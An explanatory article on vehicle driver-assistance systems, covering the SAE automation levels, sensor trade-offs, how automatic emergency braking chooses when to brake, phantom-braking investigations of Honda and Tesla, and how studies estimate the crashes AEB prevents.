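# Automatic emergency braking and other driver-assistance systems: from brief intervention to continuous control

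## What driver-assistance systems do and how they are classified

Driver-assistance systems warn the driver of a road vehicle, intervene briefly in a hazard, or take on part of the steering and speed control while a person remains the driver. The motor industry calls them ADAS, short for advanced driver-assistance systems. They range from automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes for a second or two when a collision ahead is imminent, to systems that steer, accelerate and brake for most of a journey while the driver supervises.

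Carmakers sell these functions under many brand names. The usual shared terminology comes from J3016, a standard published by SAE International, an association of engineers that writes voluntary standards. The 2021 version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, sorts systems into six levels numbered 0 to 5. SAE first issued J3016 in January 2014, adopting most of a scheme from BASt, the German Federal Highway Research Institute, and adding Level 5. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the same levels, according to *Advanced driver assistance*, Mueller's overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers.

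SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) replaced the 2021 edition in September 2026. The new edition keeps the six levels and the rule about which functions count as automation, but describes each level in plainer words.

### The driving task and its conditions

J3016 rests on a definition of driving. The "dynamic driving task" is everything someone has to do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. Choosing a destination, a route or a departure time falls outside it. SAE International divides the task into six parts:

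- steering
- accelerating and braking
- monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response
- carrying out that response
- planning manoeuvres, such as a lane change
- making the vehicle noticeable to others with lights, horn and signals

The two middle items, monitoring and responding, are together called "object and event detection and response". The levels differ mostly in this respect. A system can keep a car in its lane and at a steady distance from the vehicle ahead, yet be unable to recognise a tyre on the road or a police officer directing traffic.

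Every system below Level 5 that controls the car continuously also has an operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. These can include road type, speed, weather, time of day and visible lane markings, and all of them have to hold at once. One example is Ford's BlueCruise in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, described in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US crash investigator. BlueCruise's hands-free mode works only on certain mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, at cruising speeds up to 80 mph, with lane markings visible on both sides. A second mode, which requires hands on the wheel, has no restriction on road type and allows speeds up to 113 mph.

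J3016 requires systems at Levels 3 and 4 to block their own operation outside their domain. It does not require this at Levels 1 and 2, so the driver may have to judge whether conditions are suitable.

### Why emergency braking is Level 0

AEB can stop a car without any action by the driver, but it counts as "no driving automation" because its control is not "sustained". SAE International calls control sustained when a system performs part of the driving task both during external events and between them. AEB acts only when a collision is imminent, and the driver performs the whole task just before and just after. How hard the system brakes does not affect its classification.

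Plain cruise control is also Level 0 because, although it can hold 70 mph for hours, it does not respond to other vehicles. Adaptive cruise control is above Level 0 because it also slows down behind a slower vehicle and speeds up when the lane clears.

Steering assistance can also be either momentary or sustained. Lane departure prevention is a momentary intervention because it nudges a drifting car back and then stops acting, whereas lane centring steers continuously. The term "lane keeping assistance" is commonly used for both. J3016 lists it among the momentary functions it excludes. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a critical study of the standard, uses it for continuous centring and places it at Level 1. The name alone therefore does not show whether a system steers continuously or only at the edge of the lane.

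### The six levels

Level 0 covers everything in which the driver performs the whole task, with or without warnings and emergency interventions. AEB is the obvious example.

Level 1 is sustained control of either steering or speed, but not both. Adaptive cruise control or lane centring alone is Level 1. Using them together is Level 2, partial automation; Mueller gives BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist as examples. A Level 2 system does most of the steering and pedal work, but the driver must keep watching the road because the system detects only some objects and events. The driver has to notice what it misses and act at once. The 2026 edition's description of Level 2 includes "continual driver supervision necessary and driver intervention when needed".

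At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task within its domain, including detecting hazards. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must respond when the system issues a takeover request or when something on the car has obviously broken. SAE International distinguishes this receptiveness from the monitoring required at Level 2 with the example of a fire alarm, which people can react to without having monitored it. After requesting a takeover, a Level 3 system must keep driving for at least several seconds. Mercedes-Benz was the first carmaker to offer such a system to US consumers, in the 2024 model year.

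A Level 4 system brings the vehicle to a safe stop by itself if it fails or reaches the edge of its domain. Nobody has to take over, so everyone on board is a passenger and may be asleep. Waymo's driverless taxis are the best-known example. They mark the upper limit of this report's subject because they replace the driver rather than assist one. A Level 5 system, which does not exist, would drive itself wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could drive.

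A level describes the function that is running, not the car, so one car can move between Levels 0, 1 and 2 during a single trip. The table lists the main functions below Level 3.

| System | Level | What it controls | For how long | What triggers it | What the driver must still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision warning | 0 | Nothing; it gives an alert | Seconds | A likely collision ahead | Brake or steer |
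| Automatic emergency braking | 0 | Brakes | A second or two | An imminent collision, with too little braking or none from the driver | All the driving before and after |
| Lane departure prevention | 0 | Steering or light braking | Seconds | A drift towards the lane marking without a turn signal | Steer |
| Blind-spot detection | 0 | Usually nothing; some versions brake or steer | While another vehicle is close | A vehicle in or near the blind spot | Check, and decide whether to change lanes |
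| Rear automatic braking | 0 | Brakes | Seconds | An object behind a reversing car | Look behind and control the car |
| Adaptive cruise control | 1 | Speed and following distance | Until the driver ends it | The driver's command | Steer, watch the road, brake if the system does not |
| Lane centring | 1 | Steering | While it can detect the lane | The driver's command | Control speed, watch the road, correct the steering |
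| Partial automation, hands on | 2 | Steering and speed | Long stretches of driving | The driver's command | Watch the road, hold the wheel, take over at once |
| Partial automation, hands free | 2 | Steering and speed | Long stretches, on permitted roads | The driver's command | Watch the road, take over at once |

### What the levels leave out

A level describes who is supposed to do what, not how well they do it, so a poor system and an excellent one can share a level. SAE International states that the levels are categories rather than grades, and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. It also states that no test can establish a system's level, because the manufacturer assigns it according to what the design is meant to do. The level stays the same if the driver stops watching the road, because an inattentive driver still has the role of driver even while neglecting it.

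The level number also does not show which roads a system can be used on. BlueCruise's hands-free mode works only on mapped highways. In December 2026 Mercedes-Benz is opening early access in selected Californian cities to MB.Drive Assist Pro, which Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, describes as a point-to-point assistance system. Such trips involve junctions, parked cars and people crossing the street. Both products are Level 2 because the driver must supervise throughout, but the job of supervising is very different in each.

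Kim and colleagues object that a single scale from 0 to 5 mixes the system's abilities with the person's duties and invites people to read the levels as a ladder. They found suppliers advertising "L2+", although J3016 forbids fractional or qualified levels. The owner's manuals they examined for several Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and BlueCruise, did not use the levels. They also cite a survey by Harms and colleagues in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, when not even a Level 3 car was on sale in Europe. The study's own evidence is thin, consisting of a three-hour workshop with seven experts and a selective reading of manuals and advertisements. The survey does not show that the levels caused the consumers' mistake, and brand names containing "pilot" are at least as likely to have caused it.

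Part of the complaint is about how people quote the standard. J3016 already says that an accurate description needs both the level and the operational design domain, but hardly anyone outside engineering gives the domain. The 2026 edition usefully states that it is "not a safety standard", but its short descriptions leave Level 2 as a single category.

Carmakers and journalists often classify systems by what the driver must do with their hands and eyes. "Hands-on" systems require a hand on the wheel and eyes on the road. "Hands-off" systems require only eyes on the road. "Eyes-off" systems require neither while they are running, which corresponds to Level 3 or above. These terms distinguish two kinds of Level 2 system, and drivers can follow them as instructions. UN Regulation 171, which governs continuous assistance in Europe and elsewhere, also treats hands-off operation separately.

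Labels such as "hands-off" can also be misleading or incomplete. "Hands-off" can suggest that the driver no longer has to steer, but the driver must be ready to steer at any moment. The term also doesn't specify whether the system works on motorways or city streets. A hand on the wheel doesn't prove that the driver is paying attention, so cars increasingly use cameras to monitor the driver. BASt and Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, prefer the terms assisted, automated and autonomous driving, which make responsibility clearer but give less detail about everything else. For a buyer, "hands off, eyes on, mapped highways only, up to 80 mph" is more useful than any single label.

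### Cameras, radar and lidar

All of these systems depend on sensors that measure some things well and others badly, which explains many of the failures drivers encounter.

A camera records fine detail and colour. Software can use its images to pick out lane markings, read signs and tell a pedestrian from a post. A single camera does not measure distance, so the software has to infer it, for instance from an object's apparent size. If an object of true width W spans w pixels, its distance is Z = fW/w, where f is the focal length in pixels. For a camera with 30 pixels per degree, a car 1.8 metres wide and 150 metres away covers about 21 pixels, so a one-pixel error shifts the estimate by about 7 metres. Darkness, glare, heavy rain and a dirty lens degrade the images. Even a perfect camera can miss lane markings that are worn or covered by snow.

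Radar measures distance by sending out radio waves and timing their echo. The shift in the echo's frequency, the Doppler effect, gives the closing speed directly. Radar works in the dark and copes well with fog and rain, but it is less good at measuring direction. If a radar can separate two objects only when they are at least 3 degrees apart, for example, then at 150 metres they must be nearly 8 metres apart, which is more than the width of two motorway lanes. The echo of a car in the lane ahead may therefore merge with that of something beside the road. Many car radars also measure height poorly, so a bridge over the road can look like an obstacle on it.

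Stationary objects are the hardest case. A car travelling at 70 mph closes on a stopped vehicle, a road sign or a bridge at about 70 mph, so its radar cannot distinguish them by closing speed, which is what it measures best.

Lidar (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser pulses, much as radar does with radio waves. It scans the scene and produces a cloud of points, each with an accurate distance. Software can use these points to work out an object's shape and position, even at night. Fog, spray and falling snow scatter the light, distant dark surfaces reflect little of it back, and the points become sparser with distance. Most lidars do not measure speed directly, and none can detect the colour of a traffic light. Lidar has also cost more than cameras and radar, and many driver-assistance systems do not use it.

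Combining the measurements is called sensor fusion. Commonly, software first converts each sensor's detections to the same coordinates and the same moment. It then matches detections that appear to come from the same object, such as a radar echo and a car in the camera image. It merges the matched estimates, giving more weight to the sensor that measures each quantity more accurately, so direction and object type come mainly from the camera, and distance and speed mainly from the radar. Finally, it tracks the object over successive measurements, and confidence rises or falls as new ones agree or conflict. Other designs feed less processed data from all the sensors into one neural network, which learns to do the matching.

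Fusion mainly lets engineers choose which errors to reduce. If a camera and a radar each miss 5% of real obstacles, and their misses are independent, a system that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses only 0.25%, but it also brakes for every false alarm from either one. A system that brakes only when both agree avoids most false alarms but misses nearly 10% of obstacles. In practice, the sensors' misses are not independent, because the same difficult scene can cause both to miss an obstacle.

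The Mach-E shows several such choices in one car. It has a forward camera and five radars but no lidar. NTSB reports that its forward collision warning can sound on radar evidence alone if the object is moving, whereas AEB, where a mistake is more serious, relies on camera and radar together. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles, meaning those the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because, at long range and high speed, the system would too often mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars and brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph limit. Hands-free BlueCruise uses this cruise control and runs up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph only AEB or the driver can brake for a stationary car in the lane.

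## How automatic emergency braking decides to act

In June 2003 Honda began selling a version of the Inspire, a saloon for the Japanese market, that could brake by itself when a rear-end collision looked likely. Honda (2003) called the technology, which was designed to make crashes less severe, the world's first "Collision Mitigation Brake System". A radar detected vehicles up to about 100 metres ahead within a 16-degree arc, while other sensors measured the car's speed, steering angle and rate of turn. When the system detected a possible collision, it sounded an alarm and displayed the word "BRAKE" on the instrument panel. If the gap kept shrinking, the car braked lightly and tugged the seat belt two or three times. Once the computer calculated that a collision was unavoidable, the car braked hard and pulled the belt tight. CBS News' *New Car Warns Of Impending Crash* reports that Toyota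 had recently brought out a similar warning system.

Volvo took a different approach in 2008 with City Safety, which was standard on the XC60. The system used a short-range laser sensor behind the windscreen and worked only up to 30 km/h (about 19 mph), the speeds at which drivers bump into the car in front in slow traffic. It braked without warning the driver first, and could prevent the crash if the closing speed was below about 15 km/h (9 mph).

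Current systems do both jobs, and most follow much the same steps, which the following example shows in order. A car is travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, and its driver is looking at the centre screen. The last car of a stationary queue is ahead in the same lane.

### From detection to a predicted path

The sensors produce a new list of detections many times a second. For each object it is already tracking, the software predicts where the next detection should appear, compares that with the measurement, and corrects its estimate of the object's position and speed. Many trackers use some version of the Kalman filter, a method that averages a prediction and a noisy measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable.

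A single detection is poor evidence of an object, because stray echoes and odd shadows usually vanish by the next measurement. Designers therefore require an object to persist across several measurements. If the software needs five consecutive detections at 20 per second, confirming the queue takes a quarter of a second, during which the car travels 5 metres.

The software must then work out whether the object is in the way. It estimates the car's path from its speed and rate of turn. On a bend of radius R, the path shifts sideways by about d²/2R over a distance d. With a radius of 500 metres, the shift over 60 metres is 3.6 metres, roughly the width of a lane. A stationary car straight ahead may therefore be in the next lane, and the obstacle in the car's path may be off to one side.

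Bends also cause false activations. Suppose a driver is approaching a bend with a car parked on the outside of it. Until the driver begins to turn, the system predicts a straight path that runs into the parked car. Half a second later the driver turns, and the predicted path no longer meets the parked car. Lane markings help where the camera can see them, because they show where the road goes before the car follows it.

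Other people's movements are harder to predict. A pedestrian walking towards the kerb at 1.5 metres per second may stop there, as most people do, or may be 3 metres further on in two seconds, perhaps in front of the car. Waiting makes the software's prediction more accurate but leaves the car less distance in which to brake.

### Measuring the threat

Two quantities do most of the work. One is time to collision, the gap d divided by the closing speed v:

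time to collision = d / v

The other is the deceleration the car would need in order to stop just short of the obstacle:

required deceleration = v² / 2d

The second formula follows from the ordinary stopping distance. A car braking at a constant rate a travels v²/2a before it stops. Setting that distance equal to the gap d and solving for a gives v²/2d. If the vehicle ahead is moving at a constant speed, the same formula, with v still the closing speed, gives the braking needed to match its speed before contact.

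The table applies both formulas to the car approaching the queue at 20 metres per second. One g, the acceleration of gravity, is 9.8 metres per second squared, about the hardest a modern car with good tyres can brake on a dry road.

| Gap to the queue | Time to collision | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 5 s | 0.2 g |
| 60 m | 3 s | 0.3 g |
| 40 m | 2 s | 0.5 g |
| 30 m | 1.5 s | 0.7 g |
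| 20 m | 1 s | 1.0 g |
| 10 m | 0.5 s | 2.0 g |

While the car keeps its speed, time to collision falls steadily, but the required deceleration rises slowly and then very fast. Moderately hard braking is enough at 40 metres, but by 20 metres the car must brake perfectly to stop in time. On a wet road that allows only 0.7 g, it must brake fully by 30 metres, and the software may not have a good estimate of the grip until the brakes are on.

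Neither time to collision nor required deceleration is enough alone to decide when to brake. The required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the time to collision, so the same time to collision requires harder braking at a higher closing speed. With 1.5 seconds left, a car closing at 25 mph needs less than 0.4 g, while a car closing at 70 mph needs more than 1 g and can no longer stop in time. A fixed threshold of 1.5 seconds would therefore leave time to spare in town but trigger braking too late on a motorway.

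Time to collision also gives no warning when two cars travel at the same speed. Suppose both are doing 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and the leader starts braking at 6 metres per second squared. The closing speed at that instant is zero, so time to collision is undefined. But the leader will stop in 33 metres, so the follower has 53 metres to stop, which takes nearly 0.4 g of braking even if the follower reacts instantly. Systems therefore also estimate how hard the vehicle ahead is slowing.

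### Why designers delay braking

A driver can avoid a stationary car by steering round it. Moving sideways by a distance y at a sideways acceleration a takes a time of √(2y/a), whatever the car's speed. A hard swerve of 2 metres at 0.7 g takes about 0.76 seconds. The time needed to stop grows in proportion to speed, so above a certain speed a driver can still swerve clear when it is too late to stop by braking.

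The next table compares the two, assuming 1 g of braking, the same 0.7 g swerve, and a 0.2-second delay before either takes effect.

| Speed | Braking must start by | A swerve must start by |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 9 m | 11 m |
| 45 mph | 25 m | 19 m |
| 62 mph | 45 m | 27 m |
| 74 mph | 62 m | 32 m |

With these figures, the crossover speed is about 33 mph. At 62 mph, there is an 18-metre stretch in which braking cannot prevent the crash but steering can, if the driver is skilful and the next lane is empty. At 25 mph, braking still works when it is too late to swerve.

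This matters because drivers often head towards a slower car that they intend to overtake, and may come quite close before pulling out. Someone turning right may aim for the gap that a crossing car is about to leave. If the car braked hard at the last point where braking could prevent a crash, it would sometimes interrupt these ordinary manoeuvres. It could also prevent the driver from swerving clear, because tyres have limited grip and hard braking leaves less of it for turning.

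The cautious rule is to brake fully only when neither braking nor steering can avoid the collision. Almost nobody objects to braking then, but at high speed it comes too late to do more than reduce the force of the impact. At low speed the rule doesn't have this drawback, because the chance to steer clear disappears before the chance to stop. This largely explains why Volvo could promise in 2008 that City Safety would prevent crashes, while Honda promised that its system for faster traffic would make them less severe.

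Designers have since made the software brake earlier by giving it more information. A camera can show that a vehicle or barrier is blocking the next lane, which rules out a swerve. A driver who is turning the wheel or has just signalled is more likely to be overtaking, so the software can wait a little longer. If the driver is doing neither, the software has less reason to wait, because the driver may be looking at the centre screen and not about to swerve.

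### Warning, partial braking and full braking

Suppose the car in the example has fairly cautious thresholds, like those designers chose in the early years. It warns the driver at 2.6 seconds to collision, brakes at 0.4 g from 1.6 seconds, and brakes at 1 g from 0.6 seconds. These figures are invented for illustration.

The warning comes 52 metres from the queue. Whether that is early enough depends on how quickly the driver responds. NTSB cites a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard after glancing inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds, and 2 seconds after looking away for more than 1.6 seconds. A driver who responds after 1.5 seconds has 22 metres left, just enough to stop from 45 mph with perfect braking. After 2 seconds, only 12 metres are left, and the driver can avoid a crash only by steering clear. An earlier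 warning would help the slower driver, but it would also sound in many cases where the driver was about to brake anyway.

As in the Mach-E, automatic braking usually needs stronger evidence than a warning does. According to NTSB, manufacturers may delay or rule out automatic braking for a stationary vehicle that only the radar has detected. In one of the BlueCruise crashes, the system requested a warning 0.2 seconds before impact and never requested braking.

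At about the time of the warning, many systems pre-charge the brakes. A pump raises the pressure slightly, so that the pads just touch the discs without noticeably slowing the car. The pads then have no slack to take up in the emergency. Braking a tenth of a second sooner shortens the stopping distance by 2 metres at this speed. The software may also make the pedal more sensitive, so that a hesitant press produces full braking. Honda included a similar feature in 2003. If the driver touched the brake during the second stage, the system treated it as an emergency stop and added the missing pressure.

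Partial braking starts at 32 metres. It slows the car somewhat and gives the driver a warning they can feel. If the threat turns out not to be real, the car can release the brakes after losing a few miles per hour.

In this example the driver still does nothing. Because the car is slowing, its time to collision now falls less quickly, and full braking does not begin until 1.3 seconds later, with the car doing 33 mph and 9 metres from the queue. It hits the last car at about 15 mph. The impact has about a ninth of the energy it would have had at 45 mph, which may well be the difference between a damaged bumper and a serious injury. Full braking from 32 metres, however, would have stopped the car with more than 11 metres to spare. The 15 mph impact is what the designers accepted in exchange for not braking hard on drivers who were about to steer away. (These figures leave out the time the brakes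 take to build up pressure.)

The driver can interrupt the sequence at any point. A firm push on the accelerator or a sharp turn of the wheel usually cancels the braking, on the assumption that the driver has seen something the sensors have not detected. If the driver brakes, the car typically applies whichever braking demand is stronger, the driver's or the system's. After stopping the car, most systems hold it still for a moment and then return control to the driver.

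Override is hard to design because the system must distinguish deliberate pressure on the accelerator from accidental pressure. A distracted driver's foot may already be resting on the pedal when the emergency begins. But if the system ignores the pedal too readily, a driver whose car is braking for no reason on a motorway cannot cancel the braking. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024), a letter to Honda, shows how many of these details affect safety. The regulator asked how hard each stage can brake, how quickly the braking builds up, how long it can last and whether it continues at a standstill. It also asked whether a driver must release the accelerator fully before pressing it again to override the system.

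### What 12 mph adds

The NTSB calculated how speed affects whether a car can stop in time, assuming braking at 1 g and a build-up time of 0.2 seconds. A car travelling at 62 mph must start braking at least 146 feet (about 45 metres) from a stationary vehicle to avoid hitting it. A car travelling at 74 mph that starts braking at the same point would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph.

Treating the build-up as a 0.2-second delay, during which the car does not slow at all, reproduces NTSB's distance to within a foot. At 62 mph the car covers 18 feet during the delay and needs another 129 feet to stop at 1 g. At 74 mph it covers 22 feet during the delay, which leaves 124 feet for braking. The speed at impact is then about 42 mph, calculated as the square root of v² − 2as, where v is the initial speed, a is the deceleration and s is the distance left for braking.

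NTSB's 39 mph is slightly lower, so NTSB must have treated the build-up of braking differently or rounded along the way. If the braking rises steadily over the 0.2 seconds, the impact is at about 38 mph, but the car at 62 mph then needs only about 138 feet. No single simple assumption gives both of NTSB's numbers, but the 3 mph difference doesn't change the conclusion.

A car braking from 74 mph hits the obstacle at around 40 mph when the same braking would just stop a car travelling at 62 mph, because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed. Braking at a given rate over a given distance removes the same amount of energy from either car. This is all of the slower car's energy, but the faster car is left with energy proportional to 74² − 62², and the square root of that difference is about 40.

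Even braking that starts too late to prevent a crash can save lives by reducing the impact speed. In an analysis of US crash data by Doecke and colleagues, cited by the NTSB, the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. This is a reason to brake early and on weaker evidence, though false activations are the main argument against doing so.

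### Missed hazards and false activations

Real emergencies are much rarer than harmless situations that resemble them, so even a very accurate system can brake by mistake more often than it meets a real emergency. Suppose a driver meets one real emergency every 100,000 miles and one ambiguous but harmless object every mile, such as a bridge, a metal plate in the road or a parked car on a bend. If the system brakes by mistake for one in 10,000 of these objects, it judges 99.99% of them correctly but still brakes falsely ten times for each real emergency.

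Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would experience false braking about once every ten months and a real emergency about once every eight years. Many drivers would switch AEB off, because for years they would only have experienced it braking unnecessarily.

Requiring stronger evidence before braking would prevent some false alarms, but the car would also miss more real hazards. Suppose the software gives every object a single score for how dangerous it appears. Scores for harmless objects and real hazards follow bell curves of the same width, and the average hazard scores five standard deviations above the average harmless object. The designer picks the score at which the car brakes. The following results are also invented.

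| Harmless objects that trigger braking | False brakings per real emergency | Real emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 40% |

Using a stricter threshold to cut false brakings from ten to one would more than double the share of emergencies missed. Engineers call the full set of such choices a receiver operating characteristic curve. The requirements NHTSA asked Honda to describe included this curve and the false positive rate. Changing the threshold only moves the system along the curve. To reduce both false brakings and missed emergencies, engineers have to separate the two kinds of object more clearly, with better sensors, better software or more time to observe. If the gap between the averages grew from five standard deviations to six, the strictest threshold in the table would miss about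 11% of emergencies instead of 40%.

Real errors are less random than this. A bridge that causes a radar error today will probably cause one tomorrow, so a commuter who passes under it may experience false braking every week while most owners of the same model never do. A low average rate of false braking can therefore hide a serious problem for a few people.

The two kinds of error also differ in their consequences and in who gets the blame. If AEB misses a hazard, the driver is no worse off than in a car without it, unless they were relying on the system. If it brakes for no reason on a busy motorway, it may cause a crash. Most false activations probably do no more than frighten people, so counting injuries alone might favour a fairly sensitive system. But carmakers are held responsible more directly for crashes their systems cause than for those the systems fail to prevent, and drivers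 may switch off a system that often brakes for no reason. Regulators have an interest in both errors, and the US standard for AEB includes tests for false activation as well as for stopping.

### The Honda investigation

The best-documented dispute over false activation concerns the CR-V and the Accord, two of Honda's most popular models in the United States. Their AEB, the Collision Mitigation Braking System, descends from the 2003 system and has almost the same name.

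When NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in February 2022, it had 278 complaints about an estimated 1.73 million cars from model years 2017 to 2019, according to its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022). Drivers alleged that their cars had braked at random and without warning when nothing was in the way, sometimes losing a lot of speed. Six complaints alleged a collision with minor injuries. The main danger NHTSA identified was that a vehicle behind would hit the braking car.

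In April 2024 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Carrier Management (2024) describes as a mandatory step before the regulator can demand a recall. The investigation now covered about 3 million cars, including models up to 2022. NHTSA had received 1,294 consumer complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. After adding reports from Honda and other sources and removing duplicates, it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. Carrier Management's figure of 2,876 "consumer complaints" probably includes reports made to Honda as well as those sent to NHTSA. By July 2024 NHTSA itself had received 1,397 complaints.

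The 1,294 complaints, about one for every 2,300 cars, show that many drivers had similar experiences, but they cannot be used to calculate the rate of false activation. Most people who experience a false braking never write to a regulator, so the true number of events is probably much higher. But some complaints may describe braking for a real hazard that the driver had not noticed. About 2.4% of the complaints alleged a crash. Crashes must make up a smaller share of all false brakings, because drivers who crash have more reason to complain.

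Honda replied that some customers possibly had "an inadequate understanding" of the system and its limitations. That could be true in individual cases. A driver following a bend past a parked car knows that there is no danger, and will regard the braking as a fault even if the software worked as designed. But this is a weak defence, because the braking is just as frightening to the driver behind whether or not the owner understands the system.

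Many owners also alleged that dealers could not reproduce the problem or told them it was normal. Failure to reproduce it is weak evidence of anything, because at the invented rate above of ten false brakings per 100,000 miles, a ten-mile test drive would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing one.

Data stored in the cars are more informative. In its July 2024 letter, NHTSA asked Honda for the records of braking events closest to each reported incident, including the speed before and after, the duration, the hardest braking commanded, whether AEB had commanded it, and at which stage. Such records can show whether a car braked by itself and how hard, but they may not show that the road was clear.

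In January 2025, NHTSA upgraded a related investigation of the Honda Insight and Passport. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers about 295,000 cars and 475 reports, including three of alleged crashes. Again, Honda suggested that customers might have misunderstood the system, and owners said dealers had called the braking normal.

Owners sued Honda in a 2018 class action that reached a federal jury in California in March 2026. It covered more than 100,000 drivers, according to Law360's *Kathleen A. Cadena et al v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc*. Honda's lawyers argued that the braking system was imperfect, as any such system must be, but not defective, and pointed to the limitations listed in the owner's manual and the button that turns the system off. The jury rejected the contract claims but could not agree on a claim under a California consumer protection law,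 according to Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026). *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial*, on CarComplaints.com, reports an outright victory and omits the deadlock. The verdict did not establish how often the cars brake unnecessarily.

Less than four months later, Honda offered a repair. American Honda's *Product Update* (2026), a bulletin to dealers dated July 24, attributes possible "unexpected vehicle deceleration" to "software programming issues" and instructs dealers to install new software, which takes about 18 minutes. In the accompanying message, also titled *Product Update*, Blank (2026), the company's manager of campaigns and recalls, says letters to owners are expected to start going out in late August.

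As of late 2026, this update is the latest published step in the case. Honda calls it a product update, not a recall, which would require the company to report to NHTSA how many cars it had repaired. The update covers the 2017 to 2019 CR-V and the 2018 to 2020 Accord, the same cars as the lawsuit, but not most of the later models, up to model year 2022, that NHTSA added in 2024. The bulletin gives no detail about the programming issues and does not link them to any particular crash. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that the problem was customers' misunderstanding of the system.

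### Phantom braking in Teslas

Tesla drivers made similar complaints in the same period, and their name for the problem, phantom braking, is still in use. In February 2022, the month the Honda case began, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It had received 354 complaints in the previous nine months, and the total passed 750 by that spring. Drivers described sudden braking at highway speed, often several times in one trip. NHTSA knew of no crashes or injuries when it opened the case.

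Most of the Tesla complaints concerned cars using adaptive cruise control or Autopilot, Tesla's system of continuous speed control and steering. The Honda complaints concerned AEB, which is on whenever the car is moving unless the driver has disabled it. Cruise control adjusts the speed constantly, so it has far more chances to brake for a shadow or an oncoming lorry. However, it usually brakes less hard than AEB in a full emergency stop, and drivers can avoid the problem by not using it. When the two investigations opened, Tesla's complaint rate per car was about five times Honda's, but the comparison is rough because cruise control and AEB have different purposes.

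Many owners blamed phantom braking on Tesla's switch to cameras alone. In May 2021 the company stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y in North America. The Washington Post counted 107 complaints about phantom braking in the three months to early February 2022, against 34 in the previous 22 months. The timing fits, and without radar the car has to infer distance and closing speed from camera images. But the counts alone cannot isolate the effect of removing radar, because Tesla was also selling many more cars and changing its software frequently, and press coverage prompts people to complain. Drivers had also reported phantom braking in Teslas with radar.

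In October 2021, Tesla sent a test version of its Full Self-Driving software to some customers' cars. A communication fault between two computer chips caused the software to miscalculate the speed of other objects, which could trigger false collision warnings and emergency braking. Tesla withdrew the version within about a day, sent out a correction and recalled nearly 12,000 cars. Most of them had already received the correction by the time the recall became public.

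## How many crashes emergency braking prevents

Crashes that AEB prevents don't appear in crash records, so researchers estimate their number by comparing cars that have AEB with cars that don't. The largest comparison comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which carmakers and NHTSA set up in 2018 to pool their data. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds and analyses the data.

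PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) estimated that AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49% (95% confidence interval: 48% to 50%). Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles. MITRE searched for those vehicles' identification numbers in 21.2 million police-reported crashes from 16 states and found 7.7 million matches. The interval is narrow because the study is so large, but it reflects only chance error, not any flaws in the comparison.

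### The comparison-crash method

Police reports don't record how far a car has travelled, so PARTS used a second kind of crash as a proxy for the amount of driving. This method is called quasi-induced exposure.

The relevant crash for AEB is one where the car runs into the back of another. PARTS counted two-vehicle crashes with frontal damage to the car, between 11 and 1 on a clock face, and excluded cars that were reversing or parked. In the comparison crash, another driver runs into the back of the car. AEB responds to what is ahead, so it should have little effect on how often this happens, but more driving in traffic gives other drivers more chances to hit the car.

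Here is an invented example.

| Cars | Hit the car ahead | Hit by the car behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AEB | 800 | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| With AEB | 140 | 500 | 0.28 |

Comparing 800 with 140 would exaggerate the benefit because the cars without AEB seem to have done twice as much driving. Dividing by the comparison crashes removes this difference. Suppose the cars without AEB drive M₀ miles and hit the car ahead s₀ times per mile, the cars with AEB drive M₁ miles and do so s₁ times per mile, and other drivers hit both groups from behind c times per mile. Then:

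odds ratio = (s₁M₁ / cM₁) ÷ (s₀M₀ / cM₀) = s₁ / s₀

The mileage cancels out if c is the same for both groups. In the example, the odds ratio is 0.28/0.80, or 0.35, so AEB appears to prevent 65% of these crashes.

That figure could still be wrong if different kinds of people drive the two groups of cars, so the next table splits the same crashes by driver age.

| Driver | AEB | Hit the car ahead | Hit by the car behind | Ratio |
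|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | No | 600 | 500 | 1.2 |
| Under 30 | Yes | 60 | 100 | 0.6 |
| 30 or over | No | 200 | 500 | 0.4 |
| 30 or over | Yes | 80 | 400 | 0.2 |

Within each age group the odds ratio is 0.5, so AEB prevents half of the crashes. The first estimate of 65% was too high because drivers aged 30 or over did most of the driving with AEB, and they hit the car ahead less often than younger drivers whether or not they had it.

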